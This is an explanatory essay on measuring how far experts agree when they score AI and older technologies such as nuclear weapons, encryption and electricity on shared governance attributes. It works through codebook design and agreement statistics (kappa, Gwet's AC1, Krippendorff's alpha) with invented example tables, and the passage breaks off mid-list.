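# Inter-coder reliability when experts score AI and past technologies on shared attributes

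## Scoring technologies on shared attributes, and why agreement between coders matters

Inter-coder reliability is the degree to which differences in scores reflect differences between the things scored rather than between the scorers, when the scorers work independently and follow the same written rules. Researchers who turn newspaper articles, speeches or interviews into data routinely test for it, and journals usually expect them to report it. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because many forecasts and policy proposals about AI rest on a comparison with an older technology, such as nuclear weapons, electricity or the Internet. An analyst can compare the technologies informally, or make the comparison explicit by listing attributes, such as how widely people use a technology or how far a state can control access to it, and scoring every technology on each one.

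Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether governments will manage to restrict AI. Past technologies support different answers, so the forecaster scores AI and each past technology on the same attributes, then gives more weight to the technologies whose scores are closest to AI's. The main advantage of this procedure is that anyone can inspect it and argue with it. Its weak point is the scores for AI, because changing them can change which past technology gets the most weight.

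### How AI's scores select the past cases

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report from the research organisation RAND, scored four technologies on four attributes that matter for governing them:

| Attribute | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses risks to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
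| Has both civilian and military applications (dual use) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newcomers face high barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Relies on physical assets that a state could control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer gives AI no column but compares it with the four technologies in prose, and the comparison suggests most of the missing entries. AI is dual-use, people have associated it with risks to safety and national security from the start, and it requires a very high level of technology and expertise. The entry for physical assets is less clear. The end products of AI development are digital: code, user interfaces and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Vermeer leaves open whether anything in AI could serve the role that fissile material does in nuclear control.

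If an expert enters yes for AI on all four attributes, nuclear technology matches it on all four and each of the other technologies matches it on two, counting the Internet's "decreasing over time" as neither yes nor no. If the expert instead enters no for physical assets, nuclear technology and encryption tie at three matches. A second expert, thinking of open-source models that anyone can download, might enter no for both physical assets and high barriers. Encryption would then match AI on all four attributes and nuclear technology on two.

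The policy lesson depends on which past technology AI most resembles. Vermeer thinks a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is dangerous, costly to acquire and physically controllable. In the same report, encryption is a cautionary tale because US export controls failed to stop the spread of cryptographic algorithms and software.

A second expert could score AI differently on whether it has controllable physical assets, because the literature supports both answers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several stress how hard it is to monitor software that spreads easily and changes fast. Others, by Hatz's account, argue that inspectors could monitor AI through its chips, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Vermeer's entries could also support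 either score. The Internet and encryption both run on computing hardware and yield non-physical products, yet Vermeer gives the Internet a yes for controllable physical assets and encryption a no. A coder's score for AI will therefore depend on which of the two they reason from.

Experts also disagree about how broad a technology AI is. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and military power, classifies AI, like electricity and the computer, as a general-purpose technology, one that is pervasive, open to continual improvement and strongly complementary to other technologies. It objects to the many works that treat AI as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers.

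A single expert can score AI differently without changing their judgement of any given system, if "AI" refers to something different each time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why groups fail to coordinate, grades ten problems on five conditions, such as how strongly one party's choice harms the others and how hard an agreement is to enforce. The author supplies all the grades and combines each problem's five into an index, on which one grade step on one condition multiplies the result by about 1.58. AI governance scores highest, at 3,981, against 1,000 for nuclear-age security dilemmas. The AI grades assume transformative AI, meaning artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. For the competition over current AI, the author gives an illustrative figure of about 1,585, which is two grade steps lower. AI's score then falls from about four times the nuclear score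 to about 1.6 times.

### Content analysis in outline

Content analysis offers a procedure for checking whether a second expert would give the same scores. The researcher first chooses the units, here the technologies, and the attributes to score them on. A written codebook states what each technology includes, what each attribute and scale point means, and how to decide hard cases. Coders, the people who assign the scores, then apply the codebook to the same units without consulting one another.

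In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether scores reflect the quirks of the particular people who gave them or properties of the scored units that other people could also agree on. Their worked example uses 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger. Five observers rated the tone of the articles from 0 (a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner), though not every observer rated every article. The same design applies when experts rate technologies on breadth of use.

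Hayes and Krippendorff want the units to be a random sample, or close to one, of the cases to which the result should apply. This requirement fits past technologies poorly because nobody draws them at random. Vermeer chose the four technologies in the RAND report mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments and others had governed them.

The coders' independence matters just as much. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff lists practices that make agreement look better than it is. They include recruiting coders who are close acquaintances or have a stake in the result, training them without documenting the training, and letting them discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. A panel of AI specialists could easily involve several of these practices, since many specialists know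 one another and some work for companies with an interest in the answer. Peer review can't replace a second independent coder, because a reviewer who reads finished scores has already seen the first coder's answers. Two RAND colleagues reviewed Vermeer's report, but only one coder scored its table, so the table provides no estimate of reliability.

### Agreement, reliability, validity and accuracy

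Agreement is how closely different people's scores for the same thing match. If two coders both give electricity a 5 out of 5 for breadth of use, they agree about electricity. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024), a paper on ordinal ratings, gives the example of two experts who sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal, suspicious and pathological. The experts chose the same category for 23 of them, or 69.7%.

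Reliability is how well the scores distinguish the units from one another despite error, so it is a property of a whole set of technologies and never of one alone. If coders give steam, electricity and the computer only 4s and 5s, with no pattern to which technology gets which score, they never differ by more than a point. That looks like good agreement, but their scores cannot show which technology people used more widely. *We need to talk about reliability*, a paper on repeated measurement, points out that even an extremely accurate instrument cannot usefully distinguish cases whose true values are nearly the same. Large errors do little harm when the cases differ by much more.

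The choice of technologies strongly affects reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the technologies. Suppose the coders' errors have a variance of 0.5. In a mixed set that runs from minor gadgets to electricity, the true scores might have a variance of 2, so reliability would be 80% (2 out of 2.5). In a set of only general-purpose technologies, with a true variance of 0.25, it would drop to a third, even though the coders' errors are no larger. Vanbelle and colleagues likewise call reliability a characteristic of the population under study. They also found, in a review of research on heart-rate recordings, that authors often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably.

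Scores are valid if they measure the property they are supposed to measure. For "how far a state can control access", coders might instead score how hard governments tried to control each technology. Encryption products would then get a high score, because the United States put export controls on them. The coders would agree, and their scores would separate encryption from technologies that governments left alone. But the controls did not work, so the scores would measure governments' effort rather than their ability to control access. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) quotes Krippendorff's statement that "reliability is only a prerequisite to validity".

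Accuracy is the match between a score and a known truth. For example, if coders estimated the share of homes with electricity in 1930 from other evidence, researchers could check their estimates against an official count. Krippendorff notes that such standards are rare, and that where a full one exists there is little reason to employ coders, except to test a small sample. No such count exists for attributes like state control, so researchers compare coders with one another instead.

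Comparing coders' scores cannot reveal an error that all the coders share. Vermeer's history of nuclear weapons includes two large misjudgements of how controllable they were. After 1945 some US policymakers believed that their country could keep a monopoly on the bomb for the foreseeable future, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. By the 1960s expectations had reversed, and President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever built or acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. A panel of like-minded officials could have scored controllability in either period with hardly any disagreement and been badly wrong, scoring it too high in the 1940s and too low in the 1960s.

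Coders can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Baden and colleagues argue that some texts support more than one reading, so new coders would keep splitting in the same way. They call this valid disagreement. They write about coding texts, but scoring AI on physical assets seems similar, since its chips support a yes and its copyable weights support a no. A codebook could raise agreement by forcing all coders to give the same answer, but the score would then hide something true about the technology.

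### Coding a record and making a forecast

Coders can look up how widely people used electricity by 1930, even if the statistics are patchy, but they have to forecast how widely people will use AI by 2040. Officials in the 1960s had to make a similar forecast about how far nuclear weapons would spread, which coders today can score from the historical record.

Scoring a single attribute can involve both describing and predicting. Vermeer explains that the genetic engineering column of the table describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA. For AI, Vermeer says in the same report that the best approach to governance depends on characteristics AI will have in the future, such as the resources needed to enter the field. A column for AI would therefore mix present facts with predictions, while the columns next to it describe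 the past.

Forecasts add a source of disagreement that historical records lack, because experts can read the same evidence and still differ about events that have not happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the survey, which researchers can measure at least roughly. Disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variance across the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The panel also compared AI's forecast impact by 2040 with the historical impact of past technologies, including electricity and the printing press (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

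Coders' scores could vary more for AI than for electricity simply because they have to predict AI's future but can look up electricity's history. A fair test has to give them the same task for both technologies. They could score AI only on its use to date, or score electricity using only what people knew in some early year.

### Two questions and a missing study

The first question is whether experts disagree more about AI than about steam, electricity or nuclear weapons when the same people score all of them under the same rules. The second is whether any extra disagreement shows that AI lies outside the range of past cases, so that no combination of older technologies is a safe guide to it. Extra disagreement alone would not show this, because a vague codebook, a forecast treated as a record or two different meanings of "AI" could each produce the same spread.

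Searches of preprints and the wider web, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no direct evidence on the first question. They turned up no study in which one panel scores both AI and past technologies on one codebook and reports agreement for each technology, though they may have missed one. The RAND table and *The Tragedy of Productivity* both score several cases on common attributes, but each relies on a single person's scores.

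Risk perception researchers have asked people to rate technologies on common scales since work by Fischhoff and colleagues in 1978. Later studies covered technologies including nuclear energy, gene technology and carbon capture. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) extends the approach to AI and surveys both academic experts and the public, but they rate only AI.

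*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports how closely experts agreed. In the study, 52 AI specialists rated how far current AI could automate particular work tasks and how much human involvement was feasible, with at least two of them judging each task independently. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect reliability and 0 when scores bear no relation to the items scored, was 0.539 for the first rating and 0.511 for the second. Both are below 0.67, which Baden and colleagues describe as a widespread compromise for the minimum. Agreement might have been lower still without the reviews that the researchers added to keep the ratings of each task close together. The experts rated only tasks, and not older technologies such as steam or electricity, so we cannot tell whether AI is unusually hard to score or whether they would do about as badly with any technology.

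## What a codebook for comparing technologies has to specify

A codebook for comparing technologies has to specify which ones to include, where each begins and ends, which years a score describes, what each point on the scale means, and how to combine partial scores into a final one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, made these decisions for 24 military technologies, from firearms and submarines to cyber weapons, and published their codebook in an online appendix. They wanted to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons, such as battleships and long-range missiles, but failed to agree on limits for others, such as anti-satellite weapons.

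A coder who follows the codebook first defines the technology and its boundaries, then dates its debut and any major changes. Next, the coder scores the technology on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Finally, the coder records any attempt by states to limit the military uses by formal agreement.

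Both attributes affect whether states can agree on inspections. If military and civilian uses look alike, states need close inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon also learns about many other things, so states are reluctant to let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect arms control to fail most often for technologies with low distinguishability and high integration, a combination they call the "dead zone".

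### Which technologies count as cases

Vaynman and Volpe's set covers technologies that states have used as weapons, or as platforms that carry weapons, since about 1760. To fill it, they went through existing lists, including one of revolutions in military affairs and the US government's lists of critical technologies. The government lists were far too broad and included almost every modern innovation. They also read every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to check that the set included everything states had managed to limit.

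They exclude anything that cannot be a weapon or a platform by itself, such as components, technologies that enable or enhance weapons, support and logistics, and means of production. Coders score armoured vehicles but not their engines, and railcars that carry artillery but not railways. They exclude horse cavalry because its technology in the modern era was mostly the riders' firearms, and bayonets because they had so little effect on modern military power that states had few reasons to control them.

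AI is not among the 24 technologies, and the rule would probably exclude most of it, since the authors give electricity as an example of an enabling technology and sensors and guidance packages as examples of enhancing ones. In their conclusion, they predict that military AI systems will be hard to tell from civilian ones and that AI will become highly integrated in both realms. That forecast would put AI in the dead zone, but the authors did not score AI with the codebook.

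To show the effect of the exclusions, Vaynman and Volpe quickly scored 12 of the excluded technologies. All 12 scored high on integration, and all but stealth and communication scored low on distinguishability. The ten that scored low were high-performance computers, semiconductors, electricity, the telegraph, railways, satellite navigation, internal combustion engines, vacuum pumps, industrial manufacturing and additive manufacturing. The exclusions therefore remove many of the technologies that an analyst might think are most like AI.

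The authors have a good reason for leaving out the 12 examples. States never seriously considered limiting technologies such as electricity or railways by treaty, because they had little to gain from mutual restraint, so including them would have given the theory easy successes. But that reason applies only to a study of arms control. The authors split some of the 24 technologies into periods, which makes 29 entries. Five of these are in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. A forecaster who added the 12 excluded examples would raise the dead zone's share from 5 in 29 (17%) to 15 in 41 (37%) without changing any scores.

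The choice of attributes can depend on the choice of cases too. Vermeer picked the characteristics in the RAND table because each was present in at least one of the four past technologies, and describes them as only a subset of those that matter. A table made this way omits any property that AI has but all the older technologies lack, such as acting on a goal without step-by-step instructions.

### Where a technology begins and ends

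In the first step, the coder writes down the most widely accepted definition of the technology, the features that set it apart and any disagreement among analysts about how to categorise it. The coder also names its military and civilian forms, because the distinguishability score depends on which military form the coder compares with which civilian one.

A definition of air defence has to specify which equipment counts and which civilian technologies to set beside it. Vaynman and Volpe define air defence as the technologies for destroying hostile aircraft and missiles, which they divide into weapons and the equipment, such as radar, that finds targets. They leave out decoys and other passive defences. For the civilian side, they choose ordinary radar and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments on short flights into space. Sounding rockets are closely related to anti-aircraft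 missiles, and NASA built some of them from the leftover booster motors of retired missiles.

After finishing all four steps, the coder returns to the first and considers whether a different categorisation would have changed the scores. For air defence, the authors had excluded high-energy lasers because these were still experimental. They judged that including them later would not significantly change the result.

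Other boundaries matter more, because they can lead two careful studies to nearly opposite answers about overlapping fields. Vermeer deliberately separates recombinant DNA work and human embryo editing from synthetic biology and its applications, including biological weapons. Excluding weapons makes it less surprising that the RAND table has "no" for genetic engineering under dual use. Vaynman and Volpe include biotechnology because states have made weapons with it, and they find its military and civilian uses hard to tell apart. Dates explain part of the difference, since Vermeer's column describes the policies of 1975, but Vaynman and Volpe's entry covers 1953 to 2020, which includes 1975.

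The same problem arises with AI. Vermeer's RAND report covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Vaynman and Volpe close by discussing computing systems that learn from data and make decisions without human intervention, a category that would also include software that approves loans or steers a missile.

### Which years the score describes

A codebook has to specify the period being scored, because a technology's scores can change completely during its history. According to Vaynman and Volpe, military and civilian uses of space technology were easy to distinguish from 1957 to 1970, and the technology was narrowly used, with satellites doing a few surveillance and scientific jobs. After 1970 the uses were hard to distinguish and the technology was widely used, so a single score for its whole history would describe neither period. Military and civilian satellites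 followed similar orbits, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems.

Long-range rockets changed partly in the opposite direction, as missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads, often with the same boosters. By the end of the decade it was putting missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. The authors therefore change the score for distinguishability from low to high in 1970.

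The codebook lets the coder decide how many periods a technology needs, which makes reliability harder to test. Air defence gets a single entry from 1940 to 2020, despite the arrival of guided missiles, because its scores stayed the same throughout. The choice of periods therefore depended partly on the scores. If two coders chose periods independently this way, one might produce one row for space technology and the other two, and nobody could compare their answers row by row. A researcher testing reliability should fix the periods beforehand and give every coder the same list.

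Coders also need to know whether they may use hindsight. Vaynman and Volpe ask coders to note whether people at the time worried about telling military from civilian versions of a technology. This is a step towards as-of-date coding, in which a coder scores a past technology using only what people knew in a stated early year. But under their codebook, a coder may still use later knowledge for everything else.

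The Internet column in the RAND table seems to mix periods. Its "no" for security or safety risks fits the early years, since Vermeer explains that dangers to safety and national security were largely unforeseen when the Internet began. The entry for barriers to development, "decreasing over time", describes a trend over decades. A reader can infer from the text which period each entry covers, but a second coder given the blank table would have to guess which period to score.

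### What a high or low score means

Coders do not score the two main attributes directly. They first collect evidence on six sub-attributes, four for distinguishability and two for integration:

| Attribute | Sub-attribute | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Physical properties | Visible differences between military and civilian versions, such as size |
| Distinguishability | Development process | Separate equipment or production methods for the military version |
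| Distinguishability | Doctrine and deployment | Different patterns of use, and how hard it is to disguise one version as the other |
| Distinguishability | Conversion speed | How quickly someone could turn the civilian version into a military asset |
| Integration | Pervasiveness | The range of uses within armed forces and within the civilian economy |
| Integration | Marginal cost | The cost of each unit, and how much the technology supports or depends on other innovations |

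Vaynman and Volpe score air defence technology high on distinguishability, and all four sub-attributes support that score. Civilian air traffic radar has no missiles attached. Military radar often has to be much more sensitive and precise, so it needs its own development. Armies deploy it with command systems and sometimes camouflage it, while civilian radar stands in the open. Converting civilian radar to military use is slow because the military requirements are demanding.

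They do not define a threshold between high and low. A coder learns that slow conversion counts towards high distinguishability, but not whether "slow" means six weeks or five years. The finished cases can serve as precedents, which may work well for a coder who has read all of them, but written anchors would be easier to test. For conversion speed, a codebook could define "low" distinguishability as conversion in under a month and "high" as conversion in over a year, with a middle score for anything between.

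A two-point scale also gives the same score to very unequal technologies. Electricity and the vacuum pump both score high on integration, so a coder who expects AI to spread further than electricity did and one who expects it to spread about as far as the vacuum pump would both enter "high" and appear to agree. The scale has no overall score for "cannot tell", so a coder with little evidence about a new technology must still choose high or low.

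Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983), in *The nature of technological hazard*, used numbers instead. They described technological hazards with quantitative physical, biological and social descriptors and built a profile of each one, which they called its hazardousness. Kates later listed five marks of extremely hazardous technologies from this work in *Managing Technological Hazards*, with an example of each:

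- Some are biocides by design, such as chemical pesticides.
- Some materials do harm after a long delay and stay potent for a long time, such as asbestos.
- Some can cause catastrophes, such as jumbo jets.
- Some do harm persistently and everywhere, such as motor vehicles.
- Some could do damage on a global scale, such as acid rain.

Numerical descriptors leave less room for interpretation when someone can count what they measure. Two coders with the same accident records should count nearly the same number of car-crash deaths, whatever they think of cars. But Kates called the capacity for global damage "as-yet-unquantified", so even in this scheme the largest harms were the hardest to quantify. Coders scoring AI's potential for global damage today would face a similar difficulty.

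The list also shows that boundaries can be drawn around harms instead of technologies, since acid rain is a harm that several technologies produce together. A panel that followed this approach would score particular harms, such as automated fraud or accidents involving self-driving cars, instead of "AI". Some of these harms would have much better records than others.

Hohenemser and colleagues also tested their profile on lay people in pilot experiments. The participants understood it, and it appeared to capture a large part of lay people's concern about hazards. This is some evidence that the profile is valid, but it does not show whether two scorers working separately would give the same hazard the same profile.

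### How sub-scores combine

Vaynman and Volpe leave the coder to judge how sub-attributes combine into one score. The coder weighs them by their importance for the technology, notes any that point the other way, and settles on an overall score of high or low. Vaynman and Volpe had to do this when scoring the integration of air defence. The systems are expensive, which counts towards a low score, but armed forces use them so widely that the overall score is still high.

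Combining the four distinguishability sub-scores into an overall score takes a lot of judgement. If each sub-attribute could be either high or low, there would be 16 possible patterns. All four sub-scores would match in two of these, three would match in eight, and the remaining six would be evenly split. Real technologies may not be spread evenly over these patterns, since a technology with distinctive physical features will often have a distinctive production process too. Still, two coders could agree on every sub-score of an evenly split technology and give it opposite overall scores, because one cares more about what an inspector can see and the other about how fast a state could convert it.

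Integration has a third label, "mixed", which distinguishability lacks. Coders use it when a technology is common in one realm, military or civilian, and rare in the other, and they record both values. Artillery, for example, is widespread in armies, but its main civilian use is setting off controlled avalanches.

A fixed formula would remove the judgement at this stage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* combines five grades into an index by a set rule, so anyone who accepts the grades must accept the total. But the same weights then apply to every case, although conversion speed may matter a great deal for nuclear technology and hardly at all for warships. Vermeer avoids this problem by not combining the rows of the RAND table, which leaves readers to decide how much each one counts. Whichever method researchers choose, they should publish the sub-scores and test agreement on those as well as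 on the totals. Otherwise they cannot tell whether coders saw different facts or weighed the same facts differently.

### Would a second coder give the same scores?

The inter-coder reliability of the arms control dataset is unknown. Neither the article nor the codebook reports an inter-coder statistic, and the coding procedure doesn't require a second person to score any technology independently. The authors thank a dozen research assistants, so several people may well have worked on the cases, but not necessarily as independent coders.

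Another concern is that the same coder scores a technology's attributes and then looks up whether states managed to control it. A coder who already knows that the anti-satellite talks failed may look harder for signs that military and civilian spacecraft were indistinguishable. Coders who know the history cannot forget it, but researchers could at least have a different person code the outcomes.

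A small test would require few resources. Two or three coders could each complete the first three steps for the same ten technologies, using periods fixed in advance, and the researchers could then calculate a standard agreement coefficient.

### Scoring AI under two definitions

Vaynman and Volpe's instruction to recheck the definition matters for AI because coders may understand the term differently. One may take it to mean a frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems for working with text and code, while another may take it to mean target-recognition software, which picks out objects such as tanks in images from a camera or other sensor. Neither would normally qualify as a case, but a coder can set the exclusion rule aside, as Vaynman and Volpe did for high-performance computers.

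The scores below are illustrative. "Low" means that the sub-attribute makes military and civilian versions hard to tell apart.

| Sub-attribute | Frontier language model | Target-recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Low: the military and civilian copies can be identical files running on the same chips | Low: the code is out of sight inside a camera, drone or missile |
| Development process | Low: one training run can serve both uses | High: developers need labelled images of military equipment and tests with military sensors |
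| Doctrine and deployment | Low: staff officers can use it for writing and programming, as office workers do | High: armed forces deploy it with weapons and the units that fire them |
| Conversion speed | Low: new instructions or a little extra training may be enough | Unclear: retraining image software can be quick, but fitting it to a weapon takes longer |

Two of the four sub-scores change with the definition, and a third might. The language model is easy to score because everything indicates low distinguishability. For target-recognition software, the coder has to weigh two high sub-scores against one low and one unknown.

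The air defence case offers a precedent for scoring target-recognition software high. Radar has many civilian uses, yet Vaynman and Volpe treat military radar as distinguishable because it has special requirements and comes with missiles. They keep the score high even though they mention that a US missile defence system used off-the-shelf commercial equipment to improve its target identification. But a coder who imagines an inspector looking at a drone would probably score the software low, since the inspector cannot see whether the software is detecting tanks or diseased crops. The score also depends on whether "target-recognition software" includes the missile it guides, because including the missile would make even the physical properties distinctive.

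Integration could also change. The language model would probably score high for both military and civilian uses. Target-recognition software might be labeled "mixed", with many military uses and few civilian ones, unless the coder treats all image recognition as its civilian form.

These differences affect the conclusion about arms control. The language model falls in the dead zone with cyber weapons, where states have failed to reach agreement. Target-recognition software, if its distinguishability is high, falls near artillery and armoured vehicles, and states have negotiated limits on both. Two coders could therefore apply the same rules to "AI" correctly and still draw opposite conclusions from the same dataset.

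The codebook already contains a remedy, which is to assess notable subsets of a technology separately. AI would have several rows, each with its own definition, civilian counterpart and date. One row might cover the most capable language models on sale on 1 January 2026, as businesses and armed forces were using them that day, excluding the chips they run on and any weapons that contain them. Coders would have much less to guess about. But a forecaster who wants to know whether states will control "AI" would still have to choose a row, and experts may disagree about that choice as much as they did about the original score.

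## Agreement statistics for a whole set of technologies

An agreement statistic summarizes a table of scores as one number that measures how closely the coders' scores match. There are dozens of these statistics, and they can give very different values for the same scores. The invented table below can be used to compare them. Four coders, working separately, score six technologies on how far a state can control access, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (almost completely).

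| Technology | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C | Coder D | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Aviation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Electricity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Steam | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Internet | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| AI | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

The variance is the sum of the four scores' squared distances from their mean, divided by three (one less than the number of coders). For each past technology, three coders give the same score and the fourth differs by one point, so the variance is 0.25, but all four coders give AI different scores.

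### Two coders: percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of technologies to which two coders give the same score. Coders A and B match on three of the six technologies (nuclear weapons, aviation and electricity), so their percent agreement is 50%.

That figure is hard to interpret because some matches happen by chance. Two people who guess at random match half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. Chance matches also become more common when coders use one category much more than the others. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example of two observers who agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are statistically independent.

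Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Cohen introduced it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), and the formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement the coders reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. To find chance agreement, the researcher multiplies the share of technologies to which one coder gave a particular score by the share to which the other coder gave it, then adds up the products for all the scores. Coder A gave 5, 4, 3 and 2 once each and gave 1 twice. Coder B gave 5 and 4 once each, gave 3 and 2 twice each, and never gave 1. The products add up to 6/36, or about 0.17. The coders agreed on half of the six technologies, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.40.

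Kappa suits two coders who sort things into unordered categories, such as types of technology. It works less well on a five-point scale because every mismatch counts the same, whatever its size. Coders A and D match on four of the six technologies and have a kappa of 0.59, even though A gives AI a 1 and D gives it a 5. Coders A and B have a lower kappa, 0.40, although they never differ by more than a point.

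Cohen (1968) dealt with this in *Weighted kappa* by giving partial credit for near misses. The researcher weights each possible pair of scores by how serious the disagreement is. Weighted kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. If the weight is the squared distance between the scores, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The kappa for coders A and B then rises to 0.86, and the kappa for A and D falls to 0.45. If the weight is the distance itself, the kappa for A and B is only 0.68, so a published weighted kappa means little unless the researchers state their weights.

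Statisticians disagree about how to calculate chance agreement. Coder B never scores below coder A and is one point higher on three technologies. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's separate distribution of scores, so this difference lowers the expected agreement and raises kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff object that systematic differences between coders are a form of unreliability and should not raise the coefficient. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, avoids the problem by pooling both coders' scores before calculating chance agreement. It gives 0.37 for A and B, compared with 0.40 for kappa.

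Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, also prefer pooling as a test of reliability, but note that the two methods usually give similar results. They see some value in Cohen's version too. Advice to buy a stock deserves more confidence when it comes from an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst than from two like-minded ones. The same would be true if two coders, one who tends to trust governments and one who tends to doubt them, gave a technology the same score for state control.

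### Fleiss's kappa for larger panels

Fleiss extended Scott's pi to any number of coders in 1971. Statisticians usually call the result Fleiss's kappa, although it pools the coders' scores as pi does. It is based on agreement between pairs of coders, and four coders make six pairs. Three of the six pairs agree on each past technology, and none agree on AI. Average agreement across all six technologies is 42%, against about 20% expected by chance, so Fleiss's kappa is 0.27, compared with 0.37 when AI is excluded.

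Both values seem low for coders who never differ by more than a point on any past technology. Fleiss's kappa has the same limitation as unweighted Cohen's kappa, since a one-point gap counts as much as a four-point gap. It suits three or more coders and unordered categories, with the same number of scores for every item.

### The kappa paradox and Gwet's AC1

Kappa can be close to zero, or even negative, when coders agree on almost everything. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, wrote about paradoxes of this kind. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, illustrates the problem with two raters who sort 125 cases into two categories. In the table below, Gwet's numbers stand for two coders deciding whether each of 125 technologies has civilian uses:

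| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The coders agree on 118 of the 125 technologies, or 94.4%. But coder A says yes to 98.4% of them and coder B to 96%, so they would agree on about 94.5% by chance. Observed agreement is slightly lower, so Cohen's kappa is −0.02. If the coders had agreed on 59 yeses and 59 noes instead of 118 yeses, with the same seven disagreements, kappa would have been 0.89.

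Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, because a coder who answered "yes" every time without looking would also have agreed with a colleague most of the time. When one category is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one coder's cases in that category that the other coder also puts there. Here that share is zero, because the two coders never answer "no" for the same technology.

Gwet disagrees, arguing that only some ratings are guesses and that kappa's correction treats every rating as a possible guess. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes ratings. With more categories, the researcher calculates p × (1 − p) for each one, adds up the results and divides by the number of categories minus one. In the example, p is 0.972, so chance agreement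 is 0.054 and AC1 is 0.94.

Gwet compared the coefficients by simulating two raters who each guessed 5% of the time, with 95% of cases in one category. Across samples of 20 to 100 cases, kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 was less than 1% below it. However, the simulated raters guessed the way AC1 assumes and were always right when they didn't guess. Real experts can be confidently wrong, so the simulation doesn't establish which coefficient is better for their scores.

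The more useful coefficient depends on the purpose of the scores. If a researcher wants to find the few technologies with no civilian uses, kappa shows that these two coders cannot identify them reliably, while 94% agreement hides this. But a reader who saw only a kappa of −0.02 might wrongly think that the coders disagreed about most technologies. Publishing the table of counts avoids both mistakes.

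Kappa can easily be undefined when coders compare technologies. Vaynman and Volpe's 12 excluded technologies, which include electricity and semiconductors, all scored high on integration. If a second coder had also scored all 12 high, observed and chance agreement would both have been 100%, and kappa would have been zero divided by zero.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff introduced alpha in 1970. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

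alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between scores that different coders gave the same technology. Expected disagreement is the average difference across all pairs of scores in the table, regardless of technology. If scores for the same technology differ as much as scores picked at random, the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 1 and alpha is 0.

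The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives several options, of which three cover most uses:

- **Nominal**, for unordered categories: a match counts 0 and any mismatch counts 1.
- **Ordinal**, for ranks: the difference depends on how many of the panel's scores lie between the two ranks, including half of those at each end, and the researcher squares that number.
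- **Interval**, for scales with equal steps: the difference is the squared distance between the two scores.

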